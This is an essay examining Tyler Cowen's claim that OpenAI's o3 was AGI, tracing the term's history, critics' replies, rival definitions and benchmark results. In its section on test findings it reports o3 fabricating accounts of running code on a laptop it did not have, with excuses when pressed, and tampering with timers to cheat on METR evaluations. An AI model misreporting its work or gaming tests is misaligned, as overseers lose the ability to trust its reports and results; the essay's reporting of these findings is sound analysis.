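# Tyler Cowen's claim that OpenAI's o3 is AGI, and the dispute over what AGI means

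## What Cowen claimed in April 2025

On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released its o3 model, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he thought it was artificial general intelligence (AGI). People use that term for AI with roughly human-level ability across many kinds of task, but they disagree about what exactly it requires, and Cowen's claim started an argument about the term as much as about the model. He made the claim in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, a post of fewer than 150 words on his blog Marginal Revolution, where he also predicted that AGI would not be much of a social event. A day later he published a similarly short follow-up, *A note on o3 and AGI*.

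Cowen holds a chair in economics at George Mason University and has written 17 books. He and fellow economist Alex Tabarrok have run the blog Marginal Revolution for more than twenty years. He is also a heavy user of the models he writes about. About a week after the first post, he told the cardiologist Eric Topol in an interview, *Tyler Cowen* (2025), that he had lately been reading more from AIs, mostly o3, and less from books.

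Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new AI models on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, disagreed with Cowen. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, he praised the model but called it "definitely not AGI, not by 2025 definitions". Nathan Labenz, who hosted Mowshowitz on his podcast The Cognitive Revolution for the episode *Is o3 AGI?*, called o3 a "powerful but confusing release".

### What o3 was

o3 is a reasoning model: a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for good results) to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Earlier OpenAI models such as o1 already did this. The main addition was tools. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025), OpenAI described a model that could search the web, run Python code on a user's files and generate images, and could do so in the middle of its reasoning. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning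 here too, to train the model in when a tool was worth using as well as how to operate it.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks how summer energy use in California will compare with last year's. o3 can search for utility data, write code to forecast usage, draw a graph and explain what drives the prediction. If a search turns up something unexpected, it can search again. According to the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the models, o3 can also crop or transform images as part of its chain of thought, the running text of its reasoning. If a user uploads a blurry photo of a whiteboard, for example, o3 can enlarge or rotate it before reading it. o3 typically did all this in less than a minute.

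Developers and subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Team plans got o3 on launch day, and business and university customers were due to get it a week later. Free users could try only o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model released alongside it. Plus subscribers were limited to 50 o3 queries a week, according to Mowshowitz. Fortune (2025) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch that o3 and o4-mini were the first models that top scientists credited with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". OpenAI's announcement did not, however, call o3 AGI. The company has since removed o3 from ChatGPT, so readers can no longer follow Cowen's suggestion to test his verdict in the app.

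The users Mowshowitz quoted were more impressed by how o3 chose and combined its tools without instructions than by its raw intelligence. When Aidan McLaughlin, who worked at OpenAI, asked how likely Stanford was to follow Harvard in refusing to comply with the federal government, o3 searched the web eight times and wrote Python scripts to help with the estimate. Ben Goldhaber noticed that it started its forecasts from base rates (how often such things happen in general) without being told to. Mena Fleischman was less enthusiastic, and said using o3 felt like using o1 with several relevant Google results pasted into every prompt. By that account, a careful user could have got the same work out of o1, but hardly anyone would have gone to the trouble each time.

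Another user, who posts as Davidad, put the same thought more technically: o3 was the best "scaffold" available, meaning the machinery that lets a model search, code and think in turns, but not the best model at thinking unaided. This bears on Cowen's claim, because he judged o3 by its answers. An o3 answer mixes what the model can work out with what it has just looked up, and he made no attempt to separate the two. (Human experts look things up as well, so it isn't obvious that he needed to.)

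### Where the term came from

The term Cowen applied to o3, "artificial general intelligence", was almost thirty years old. Its first known use is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on how new technologies might upset the military balance between great powers. Gubrud argued that artificial general intelligence and molecular manufacturing together could set off a new arms race. The term did not spread through this paper.

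The term spread from a book title. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". But Peter Voss, another AI developer, told an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg had settled on the title together. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only years after choosing the title.

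Goertzel avoided the phrase "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea, because it implied that every existing system was "weak" and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. But he never thought "AGI" was precise. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, although some are more general than others, and that hardly anyone has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

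By 2025 the leading AI companies had all named AGI as their goal without agreeing on what it was. The writer Jasmine Sun asked people around San Francisco, and describes their answers in *agi (disambiguation)*. One friend told her that people would know AGI when they saw it, as in "that court case about obscenity". An AI engineer said she might as well ask when aliens would land. Sun came to think that the word is better at identifying a group of people with a shared outlook than at identifying a technical milestone.

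### The two posts

In the first post, Cowen wrote "Maybe AGI is like porn" and followed it with the line that US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart made famous in a 1964 case: "I know it when I see it." Cowen then added, "And I've seen it."

Cowen's post opens with "I think it is AGI, seriously", apparently because he expected people to take the claim as a joke. He invites readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" He dismisses the usual evidence with "Benchmarks, benchmarks, blah blah blah". He writes that AGI, "however you define it", is not much of a social event, and that people will need a long time to learn to use it properly. He does not expect securities prices to move significantly, because he thinks investors have already allowed for rapid progress in AI and probably do not care about this particular date. The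 rest of the post links to OpenAI's launch video and other people's reactions. He does not define AGI, and he offers no evidence apart from the invitation to try o3.

In the second post he linked to o3's answers to three questions, on a novelist's prose, a painter's prices and the effect of tariffs on a city in Tennessee, and wrote that human experts would struggle to do as well. He began the post by saying that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans, pretty much across the board". By the end he was claiming this for "a vast array of topics and methods", which is a weaker claim, since a vast array can still leave a lot out. In between he conceded that o3 gets some things wrong and that people can trick it, typically with questions that humans find simple.

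He also wrote, "I don't mind if you don't want to call it AGI." He wanted readers to "fess up" that o3 outperforms people, whatever they chose to call it. He had emphasized the word "AGI" in the first post, but in the second, within a day, he was willing to drop it as long as he could keep the comparison with humans. I would not call this a retraction, but a critic who attacks only the word does not address the claim Cowen cared about more.

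### Four claims that need separating

The two posts contain four claims:

- o3 is AGI.
- It matters little whether people call it AGI.
- Society will take a long time to use AGI well.
- Financial markets will not react to o3's release.

None of these claims follows from another. Someone can think that o3 falls well short of AGI and still expect slow adoption when AGI comes. Sun is close to this position. She predicts that some company will one day declare AGI, that people will argue online about whether it counts, and that the outside world will look basically the same as the day before. Someone could also accept Cowen's verdict on o3 and expect upheaval within a couple of years. A quiet day on the stock exchange can't count in favour of his verdict, because one would expect it both if he was right about o3 and if o3 was just another good product.

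Although Cowen expected people to be slow to make use of AI, he thought its consequences would be large and would take years. He denied in April 2025 that the arrival of AGI would itself be an event. He told Sana Labs, an AI company, that he expected AI to raise US growth from about 2% to 2.5%, a modest forecast by the standards of AI enthusiasts. But he told Topol that AI would soon lower the status of intellectuals, at a time when other forces were attacking them too, and that this worried him.

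Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, blurred this distinction when he replied the next day. In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025), he accused Cowen of singling out 16 April as "some sort of historic" AGI day. Cowen's title does raise the idea, but as a question, and his post goes out of its way to play down the date. Marcus also attacked the claim Cowen did make, that o3 is AGI, calling the argument "half-assed". Mowshowitz separated the issues more clearly. He expected to send o3 most of his own queries but still refused to call it AGI.

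Cowen suggested in a headline that people should perhaps call o3 AGI, which is odd if, as he also claimed, it matters little whether they do. I think he most likely used the word to make people look at o3's capability, and was happy to drop it once they did.

### Whether AGI is a matter of degree, and what Cowen said later

The tension would also disappear if Cowen saw AGI as a matter of degree, with no sharp line for a model to cross. He does not say so in either post, but some of his wording fits this view. He asks "how much smarter" AGI was supposed to be, as though it were a quantity, and he treats both the definition and the label as optional. However, "I know it when I see it" and "I've seen it" suggest something that is either present or absent. Based on the posts alone, the safest reading is that Cowen thought o3 was past any reasonable line and did not much care where the line was.

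A week later, Cowen told Topol that "one of the original definitions" of AGI was that it would usually outperform most experts, whatever the subject. He set the threshold at "90% or above" and said of o3, "we're there". He thought people who brought up o3's hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or its poor tic-tac-toe were moving the goalposts, though he allowed that such complaints were "not irrelevant".

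Cowen was still making much the same claim on 15 July 2025, when he was a guest on TBPN (2025), a live talk show about technology. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), an automated summary of the interview, he argued that AGI was already here by the original definition and that admitting the capability mattered more than debating the label. The definition in the summary differs a little from what he told Topol. It requires passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and matching human experts on intellectual tasks. With Topol, he had spoken of beating most experts and had not mentioned the Turing test. I would not give the difference much weight, because the summary's wording is not Cowen's.

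Cowen's use of the word "original" is open to question, however. Goertzel's loose description of AGI, which Sun quotes, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. It does not require beating experts. Cowen's phrase to Topol, "one of the original definitions", is therefore more defensible, although he did not say whose definition it was.

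A year later, on 8 July 2026, Cowen said outright that AGI is a matter of degree, in a talk at Google DeepMind to an audience that included many philosophers. *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026) begins with the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after its owners have replaced every plank. Cowen told the audience he was not convinced that the concept of AGI was well-defined. He fully accepted that very powerful AI existed, and he was not "a Gary Marcus sort of denialist", but he thought of it as "a continuum rather than a discrete point".

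This is hard to reconcile with having seen AGI on a particular Wednesday in April. On a continuum, "o3 is AGI" can only mean that o3 had passed some mark that somebody chose, which raises the question of why anyone should choose that mark over another. The continuum view is much more consistent with the second post, where he had already offered to give up the word. By the time of the DeepMind talk, he seemed to have little need for it. He told the audience that the newest models were better at knowing things than intellectuals like himself, and that to see this "you don't even have to talk about AGI".

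## Cowen's test for AGI and the objections to it

Cowen never set out a formal argument for calling o3 AGI, but his first post on Marginal Revolution implies one. With the missing steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. Ask o3 lots of questions.
2. Recall how smart you expected AGI to be.
3. You will find that o3 is about that smart.
4. Anything as smart as you expected AGI to be is AGI.
5. So o3 is AGI.

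Cowen gives the first two steps as instructions and expects readers to supply the third. He never mentions the fourth, which is the step most of his critics disagree with. The fourth step defines AGI by what somebody expected, whereas the usual definitions list what a system must be able to do. It also assumes that people expected AGI to be smart and nothing else. Someone who had expected AGI to be no smarter than o3, but far more reliable, could truthfully answer "no smarter" and still think o3 fell short.

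Cowen also invokes "I know it when I see it", which is a looser standard. If two people disagree after comparing o3 with their expectations, they can at least find out whether they expected different things. If one simply recognizes AGI and the other doesn't, they have little left to discuss. Justice Stewart could rely on recognition because he had a vote in the case, but nobody has that kind of authority over what counts as AGI. Mowshowitz used o3 a lot and didn't recognize it as AGI.

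### The historical definition

Cowen had proposed a more careful version of the test a year earlier in *Claude 3 Opus and AGI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution post responding to Anthropic's release of its model Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Much of the post argues against using the term AGI at all. Cowen doubted that any intelligence except God's is ever general, and gave the example of dribbling a basketball "with smarts", which Claude presumably could not do. He was half inclined to agree with the reply that this sort of intelligence doesn't matter, but pointed out that it begs the question.

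He then offered what he called a historical definition. He thought that if people had seen Claude 3 Opus five years earlier, in 2019, they would have considered it AGI, and he concluded, "In that sense we have AGI right now."

The post ends with a mock retraction, in which Cowen declares that nobody will ever build true AGI and that people in 2019 were too easily impressed by an AI that could explain a joke. "Licensing can continue and Elon is wrong," he adds, apparently referring to Elon Musk's then-new lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk claimed in the suit that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside OpenAI's licence to Microsoft. Cowen is mocking people who have a reason to deny that AGI has arrived, but his definition seems sincere.

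If it is, then by Cowen's own definition AGI existed at least thirteen months before o3, and 16 April 2025 can't have been "AGI day". He did not mention the earlier verdict on Claude 3 Opus in either of his o3 posts. The two verdicts are compatible if they rest on different expectations. Perhaps Claude 3 Opus was as smart as people in 2019 had imagined AGI, and o3 was as smart as people imagined it in 2025, after more than two years of ChatGPT had made them harder to impress. That is probably the most charitable reading, but it means Cowen raised the bar between the two posts.

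### The three example questions

The three questions in Cowen's second Marginal Revolution post were why the Chilean novelist Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, why David Burliuk's early paintings cost more than his late ones, and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. To support his claim that o3 beat the experts, Cowen said he had chatted with "the guy at the center of the Burliuk market".

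Each of these questions calls for a short essay, and none has an answer key. The first two also assume a fact (the prose is electrifying, the early work costs more) and require o3 only to explain it. The Knoxville question is the only one where later events could show that o3's answer was wrong.

Mowshowitz found o3's answers well referenced and full of enriching detail, "assuming the details check out", but "very obvious ones at heart". He illustrated this on The Cognitive Revolution by answering the questions himself. He had never heard of Burliuk, but said that if an artist doesn't keep reinventing himself, his early work is usually harder to find and counts as the original. He added that collectors now pay perhaps ten times as much for the best example of something as for the next best, a trend he didn't think o3 had mentioned. He said Bolaño writes good prose of a kind people like, and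 that tariffs will hurt Knoxville because its manufacturers, like all American manufacturers, import things. He compared o3's answer on Knoxville to a briefing for a member of Congress, which he called "the intern's job or something".

Mowshowitz attributed part of the disagreement to taste. Cowen enjoys absorbing enormous amounts of detail, while Mowshowitz wants the logic that connects the facts and forgets the rest. o3 was best at finding the right details and putting them together, so Cowen's questions happened to suit it. Mowshowitz therefore objected to the phrase "across the board", asking, "If this is across the board, then what is the board?" He suggested that Cowen's claim was mainly evidence about whoever had chosen the board.

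He also conceded that Cowen was right to care more about what a model can do and how people can use it than about what it can't do or how they can trick it. He agreed that o3 "wipes the floor" with humans if you want this kind of answer, and he found it amazing that anyone could now get one on demand.

Labenz put Cowen's test to Mowshowitz, asking how far back he would have considered o3 to be AGI. Mowshowitz instead said that o3 would have stunned him two years earlier, and certainly four years earlier. But he thought being stunned was "very different from saying it's an AGI", which he understood as a system that can do all the cognitive work humans do, wherever someone needs it. He therefore concluded that o3 was not AGI "by 2025 definitions".

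Cowen's comparison with human experts could still hold even if o3's answers were obvious, since experts' answers are often obvious too. But Mowshowitz also thought that someone with domain knowledge, or the time to acquire it, could have written these answers with a "workmanlike" effort. If so, o3's advantage on them was mostly speed, which is less than Cowen had claimed.

David Khoo, whom Mowshowitz quoted, compared Cowen to Garry Kasparov after he lost at chess to IBM's Deep Blue, and to the Go champion Lee Sedol after he lost to AlphaGo. Khoo argued that a computer had overtaken Cowen "in the narrow areas you regard yourself strong" and that this was completely different from general intelligence. The comparison fits Cowen better than it fits o3. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas o3 could cover fiction, art prices and tariffs, although all three tasks were much the same, since each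 involved gathering a lot of information and writing it up.

One of Mowshowitz's readers checked a detail in the Burliuk answer. According to o3, people had reportedly used some of the early canvases to patch chicken coops at a dacha outside Kyiv. The page o3 linked to mentioned only that tenants at a country dacha had let chickens damage the paintings. The reader allowed that this might be a small issue, and one error is little evidence of how often o3 makes them. But the error was in one of the three answers Cowen had picked to show off o3. And if Mowshowitz is right that the gist of these answers is obvious, the details are most of what o3 adds, so errors in them matter more. The reader also wrote that a smart researcher is valuable because other people can trust the work without redoing it.

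### Marcus and Benzon

The reader also thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or even GPT-4, could have answered the Bolaño and Burliuk questions about as well when those models came out. (The Knoxville question needs a web search.) This is relevant to one of Marcus's objections, that Cowen never explained why o3 met his bar when earlier models evidently had not. The post on Claude 3 Opus, which Marcus did not mention, strengthens this objection because an earlier model had already passed by Cowen's historical definition, which makes it harder to say what was special about o3. Cowen may well have felt a difference when he used o3, but he does not describe one.

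Marcus also objected that Cowen had ignored existing definitions of AGI, including Marcus's own and those of Legg, Goertzel and Voss. The classic definition, according to Marcus, is roughly that AGI can do anything cognitive that a human can. He would have had no complaint if Cowen had argued against that definition. Cowen did not do so in either post, and when he offered Topol a definition a week later, he didn't say why it was better than the others. In his defence, Cowen had long thought the concept was badly defined, which gave him little reason to choose between definitions, but it also makes it hard to see how he could be confident that a particular model was AGI.

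Bill Benzon replied to Cowen in the comments on Marginal Revolution and reprinted the reply in *AGI, really?* (2025) on his own blog, New Savanna. He had predicted several times that people would understand how language models work before anyone reached AGI. Nobody understood them yet, so Cowen's verdict, taken at face value, meant that Benzon had been wrong. Benzon was willing to believe that o3 performed spectacularly, and he didn't care about the label either, but he did not feel that o3 had refuted the "spirit" of his view. He wanted to know how such systems work, mainly for what that might reveal about the human mind.

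Cowen's test doesn't account for physical skill or for expectations like Benzon's about what people would know by the time AGI arrived. Khoo raised the issue of physical skill in reply to Benzon, citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is comparatively easy for machines while perception and movement are hard. Another commenter answered that building a machine with a body is a separate problem from building one that can do knowledge work with digital tools. Cowen had recognized in 2024, with his basketball example, that this separation can't simply be assumed, but a year later he tested o3 only with typed questions.

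### Whose expectations, and from what year

The users Mowshowitz quoted expected different things of AGI. One, posting as Emad, felt that o3 was the first model that was "all around" smarter than him. Another, Michael, thought AGI should win easily at Connect Four, since his six-year-old nephew had beaten him at it, but o3 had lost to Michael. Tomas Aguirre said o3 was not AGI because it could not make him laugh. If AGI is whatever matches a person's expectations, o3 was AGI for Emad but not for the other two, and people who expected less of AGI would think it had arrived sooner.

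A test based on expectations weakens one of Cowen's own arguments. He wrote in 2024 that people who fear AI doom are reluctant to admit that AGI has arrived, because doom is not evident. But if they sincerely expected AGI to bring doom, they are right by that test to say it isn't here.

The choice of year matters too. A respondent, Rob S, wrote that there would have been riots if someone had shown o3 to people in 2015. Cowen chose 2019 for Claude 3 Opus and gave no year for o3. He also had to guess what people in 2019 would have thought, and it isn't clear whether he meant their first reaction or their opinion after a month of use. They might have been amazed at first and later had the same complaints as everyone else.

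In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, published two months before o3's release, Cowen (2025) told readers that they were "not smart enough to notice directly" how much better a future o5 would be than o3. He expected the stronger model to do better at complex computations that no human observes, but thought that most of its extra intelligence would go to waste when it worked with people. He was writing about productivity, but his point raises a further difficulty for his test, because past a certain level, a person who asks questions can't tell a smart model from a smarter one. A user might therefore conclude that AGI would be no smarter than o3 only because a smarter model would have looked the same.

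The test could still show whether a model is AGI, just as an exam can show that two candidates both passed even if it is too easy to show which is better. But the test would fail if AGI lay above the level at which users stop noticing improvements, and Cowen gives no reason to think that it doesn't. The test may also be too coarse to distinguish weaker models, if GPT-4 really could have handled two of his three questions.

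### The case for a fixed standard

The best argument for judging AI by past expectations is that people otherwise raise the standard after every success. Cowen made a version of it in 2024, writing that sceptics like Marcus and people who fear doom both had reasons never to admit that AGI had arrived. The technology writer M.G. Siegler agreed with him in *AGI Is Here and Will Never Be*, and thought that the standard would keep rising and AI would never cross an obvious line. Holding people to what they said in 2019 would prevent this. Mowshowitz's phrase "2025 definitions" is open to the same complaint, because it suggests that there will be 2026 definitions too.

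However, people sometimes have a good reason to revise what they expected. In 2019, an AI that could explain jokes might have seemed generally intelligent, because humans who can explain jokes can usually do many other things. Language models turned out to have that ability without some of the others. Someone who therefore stops treating jokes as a sign of AGI has learned that the sign was less reliable than they thought, but still means the same thing by AGI. Cowen's argument works against people who change the meaning. To tell whether a critic has done that, one has to know what the critic originally meant by AGI, so the historical definition can't entirely replace an ordinary one.

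In 2026 other people used similar tests, with more specific expectations. In *AGI is Here*, a February post on the forum LessWrong, an author called Gordon listed four abilities he would probably have required of AGI in 2018: reasoning about new problems, making plans, achieving goals (including ones it set for itself), and making a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. He thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 clearly met the first three. He considered the fourth debatable, since neither model could make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed the equipment around the models for that. He called the result "minimum viable AGI".

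Gordon wondered whether he should have said so earlier, perhaps when Opus 4 or GPT-5 came out, but he judged those models worse on all four counts. Both came out after o3, so he would presumably have thought Cowen's announcement premature. One commenter rejected the idea of minimum viable AGI altogether, arguing that "general" only means something in contrast to "narrow", so AGI can't have exceptions. Gordon's list is easier to argue with than Cowen's invitation because it is explicit. But he wrote it in 2026, when he already knew what the models could do, as a reconstruction of what he would have said in 2018.

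In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled what sceptics like himself used to say in 2006. They said that if AI was ever going to take over, there would be warning signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AIs solving famous mathematical problems, and that would be the time to panic. Aaronson was writing in September 2026, soon after OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. He imagined sending the news of the past few weeks back twenty years, and asked whether he would have agreed then that it looked like the beginning of the singularity, the point at which AI starts to improve itself at a runaway pace. He answered yes, and said he could not take it back.

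Aaronson criticized the same habit that Cowen and Siegler had. He described a "shell game" in which people say that AI's latest feat never counted, promise to reconsider after the next one, and then don't. Four days later, Tabarrok (2026) reposted much of the essay on Marginal Revolution under the same title. One advantage of Aaronson's test over Cowen's is that other people can check whether an AI has solved a particular problem, but they can't check how smart Cowen expected AGI to be. Aaronson's test doesn't support Cowen's verdict on o3, however, because he was dating the start of a process, and the test doesn't settle whether any particular model is AGI.

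When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's Greg Brockman suggested that later observers might see it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI, according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) treats this as a historical claim, distinct from a claim that OpenAI had measured AGI and Astra had passed. It resembles Cowen's historical definition, except that Cowen could have looked up what people wrote about AGI in 2019. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

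## Rival definitions and how o3 measures up

Most of Cowen's critics judged o3 against a definition of AGI, but they didn't all use the same one. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), written by a Google DeepMind group that included Legg, reviews nine definitions and then proposes its own scheme.

The classic definition of AGI, which Legg and Goertzel popularized, is a machine "able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do". Marcus's paraphrase, anything cognitive that a human can do, is far more demanding because it includes things only some people can do, such as proving new theorems. As Morris and colleagues point out, even the classic wording doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

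OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is stricter than the classic definition because the system must outperform people and work largely on its own, but looser because abilities that nobody pays for don't count. Morris and colleagues also worry that it seems to require deployment, even though law or public opinion might keep a system from doing a job it can do. OpenAI has had a cruder test as well. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites a leaked agreement with Microsoft under which a system would count as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit.

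The DeepMind scheme separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many tasks it does that well). "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th. The scheme compares systems only with people who have the relevant skill, so it judges a system's written English against that of fluent writers. A "Competent AGI" performs at the Competent level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The chatbots of 2023 got the lowest AGI rating, "Emerging AGI", for being about as good as an unskilled human or somewhat better. Because the scheme divides AGI into levels, several older definitions can be matched to different ones. The DeepMind researchers put Legg's near Competent and OpenAI's near Virtuoso. The 90% threshold that Cowen gave Topol seems closest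 to Expert.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A system that knows everything but learns slowly would not meet this definition.

The most detailed definition came out six months after o3. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's thinking. It scores a system on ten abilities, each weighted 10%, and counts a system that scores 100% as AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Marcus is a co-author.

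| Definition | What AGI must do | Did o3 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Goertzel | The cognitive tasks people can typically do | Not if this means all such tasks; arguable if it means most |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Reach a given level on most cognitive tasks | Emerging, yes; Competent, arguable; Expert, probably not |
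| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on ten abilities | Not scored, but almost certainly not |

### What tests of o3 found

The clearest evidence against o3 comes from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a human study in which two to ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it without training. The average person scores about 60%.

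o3 got 2.9%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), which came out six days after Cowen's post. That was at medium reasoning effort. At high effort o3 returned answers to only 15 of the 120 puzzles, too few for a reliable score. It did much better on the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, where its 53% made it the strongest public model ARC Prize had tested.

In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported higher ARC-AGI-1 scores of 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Those scores came from a preview version, a different model that OpenAI had trained on some of the benchmark's public puzzles and never released to the public.

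o3's ARC-AGI-2 score means it is not AGI under ARC Prize's definition. The score also counts against o3 on a strict reading of Legg's definition, because people can typically solve these puzzles. It has little bearing on whether o3 meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work, because such work rarely involves grid puzzles.

Colin Fraser gave o3 490 additions of randomly chosen numbers, each between 40 and 100 digits long, and it got 87% right. He thought this was better than he would ever expect from a language model but worse than a computer should ever do. Few people could do 490 such sums without a mistake either, so the result doesn't show that o3 was worse than humans at arithmetic. But a person with a calculator would use it, and Mowshowitz found it strangest that o3 didn't run the sums in Python. This matters most for definitions that mention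 reliability, such as Marcus's, which Morris and colleagues quote. His definition requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

Reliability was o3's worst problem in other tests too. Transluce, a research group that studies how AI models behave, generated more than 1,000 conversations with a pre-release version that had no access to tools. In 71 of them, o3 said it had run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer. Transluce also counted 352 cases in which o3 made up detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 gave a number divisible by 3. It claimed to have checked the number with software. When the user pressed further, o3 blamed a clipboard glitch and said it had lost the real prime.

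Transluce was looking for odd behaviour, so ordinary users would not necessarily have met it in 7% of their conversations, and the version of o3 they used could run code. Still, the made-up explanations seem more damaging than the wrong answers. The charter's definition of AGI requires high autonomy, and an employee who invented a laptop to explain an answer would be hard to leave unsupervised.

METR, which tests how long a task AI agents can complete, found that o3 outperformed other public models and beat METR's projection from past trends, even though METR had only three weeks to test it and made no special effort to get the best out of it. METR also found that o3 tried to cheat in between 1% and 2% of attempts, for example by tampering with the timer that measured how fast its code ran. On one set of AI research tasks, METR caught o3 cheating in 7 of 164 attempts. If METR had counted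 those 7 as successes, o3's overall score would have been well above expert performance.

o3 also had successes. It took first place on Scale AI's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and made almost no mistakes on a reading comprehension test with stories of up to about 120,000 tokens (roughly the length of a novel). Riley Goodside, known for testing language models with unusual prompts, got it to find a path through a 200-by-200 maze in one try. The programmer Victor Taelin thought no other model was as good at spotting bugs, though he preferred others for writing code. The mathematician Daniel Litt found it excellent on hard problems when it had the right tools, but without them it disappointed him and hallucinated a lot.

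Cowen mainly claimed that o3 beat human experts, and a few of OpenAI's own tests compared the two directly. On questions about laboratory protocols, o3 scored 43% and experts scored 54%. On troubleshooting questions that are obscure to anyone without hands-on experience, o3 scored 77% and experts scored 80%. OpenAI picked these subjects because of the danger of biological weapons, so the results are weak evidence of how o3 compares with experts in art history or trade policy, where it may well have done better. But the tests do have answer keys, unlike Cowen's three questions.

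OpenAI's system card is also the best evidence on whether o3 meets the charter's definition. According to the card, o3 could competently do well-specified coding tasks but performed poorly on open-ended ones closer to a research assistant's work. If o3 could not do that job, which is mostly reading, coding and writing, it was probably far from outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

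Hendrycks and colleagues did not score o3. They gave GPT-4, from 2023, 27% and GPT-5, released a few months after o3, 57%, so o3 would presumably have scored somewhere between them. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. It got 4 points out of 10 for retrieving what it knew, which includes not hallucinating. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that compares families of AGI definitions, concludes that the 2025 systems don't meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because it requires a system to match the adult across the whole range of abilities.

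In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would get nine points for speed, although Reynolds doubts that something that can't retain new information can be generally intelligent. This is a good reason not to read 57% as "57% of the way to AGI". The objection doesn't affect the verdict on GPT-5 or o3, because a system with no memory storage can't reach 100% under any weighting that counts memory.

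### Jagged AGI

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, took a position between Cowen and his critics. In a passage Willison (2025) quoted four days after o3's release, Mollick wrote that he didn't know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, given the problems with defining the term. He thought people could credibly see them as "Jagged AGI", meaning they are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable in others that it often takes human expertise to tell which areas are which.

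One of his examples was a riddle that Goodside had altered. In the usual version, a father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he is my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Goodside cut most of the story and had the surgeon say "can", which removed the puzzle. o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. In the comments on Mollick's blog, One Useful Thing, several readers admitted they had taken the change for a typo too, and one pointed out that o3 had corrected itself on a second try. This mistake therefore isn't strong evidence that o3 lacked something people have.

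Jaggedness creates a dilemma for anyone defining AGI. If AGI has to beat all humans at all tasks, a jagged system won't qualify until it has overcome its last weakness, and by then it will be far beyond humans at nearly everything else. It would already be artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms all humans at practically every cognitive task, so AI would never be AGI without also being ASI. If the standard is lower, somebody has to decide which weaknesses to overlook. DeepMind's scheme does this with the word "most", but it has no agreed list of tasks to apply the word to. Hendrycks and colleagues do have a list, and they require only the level of an educated adult, but even under their definition a system could be superhuman at mathematics for years and still not count as AGI because it lacked a memory.

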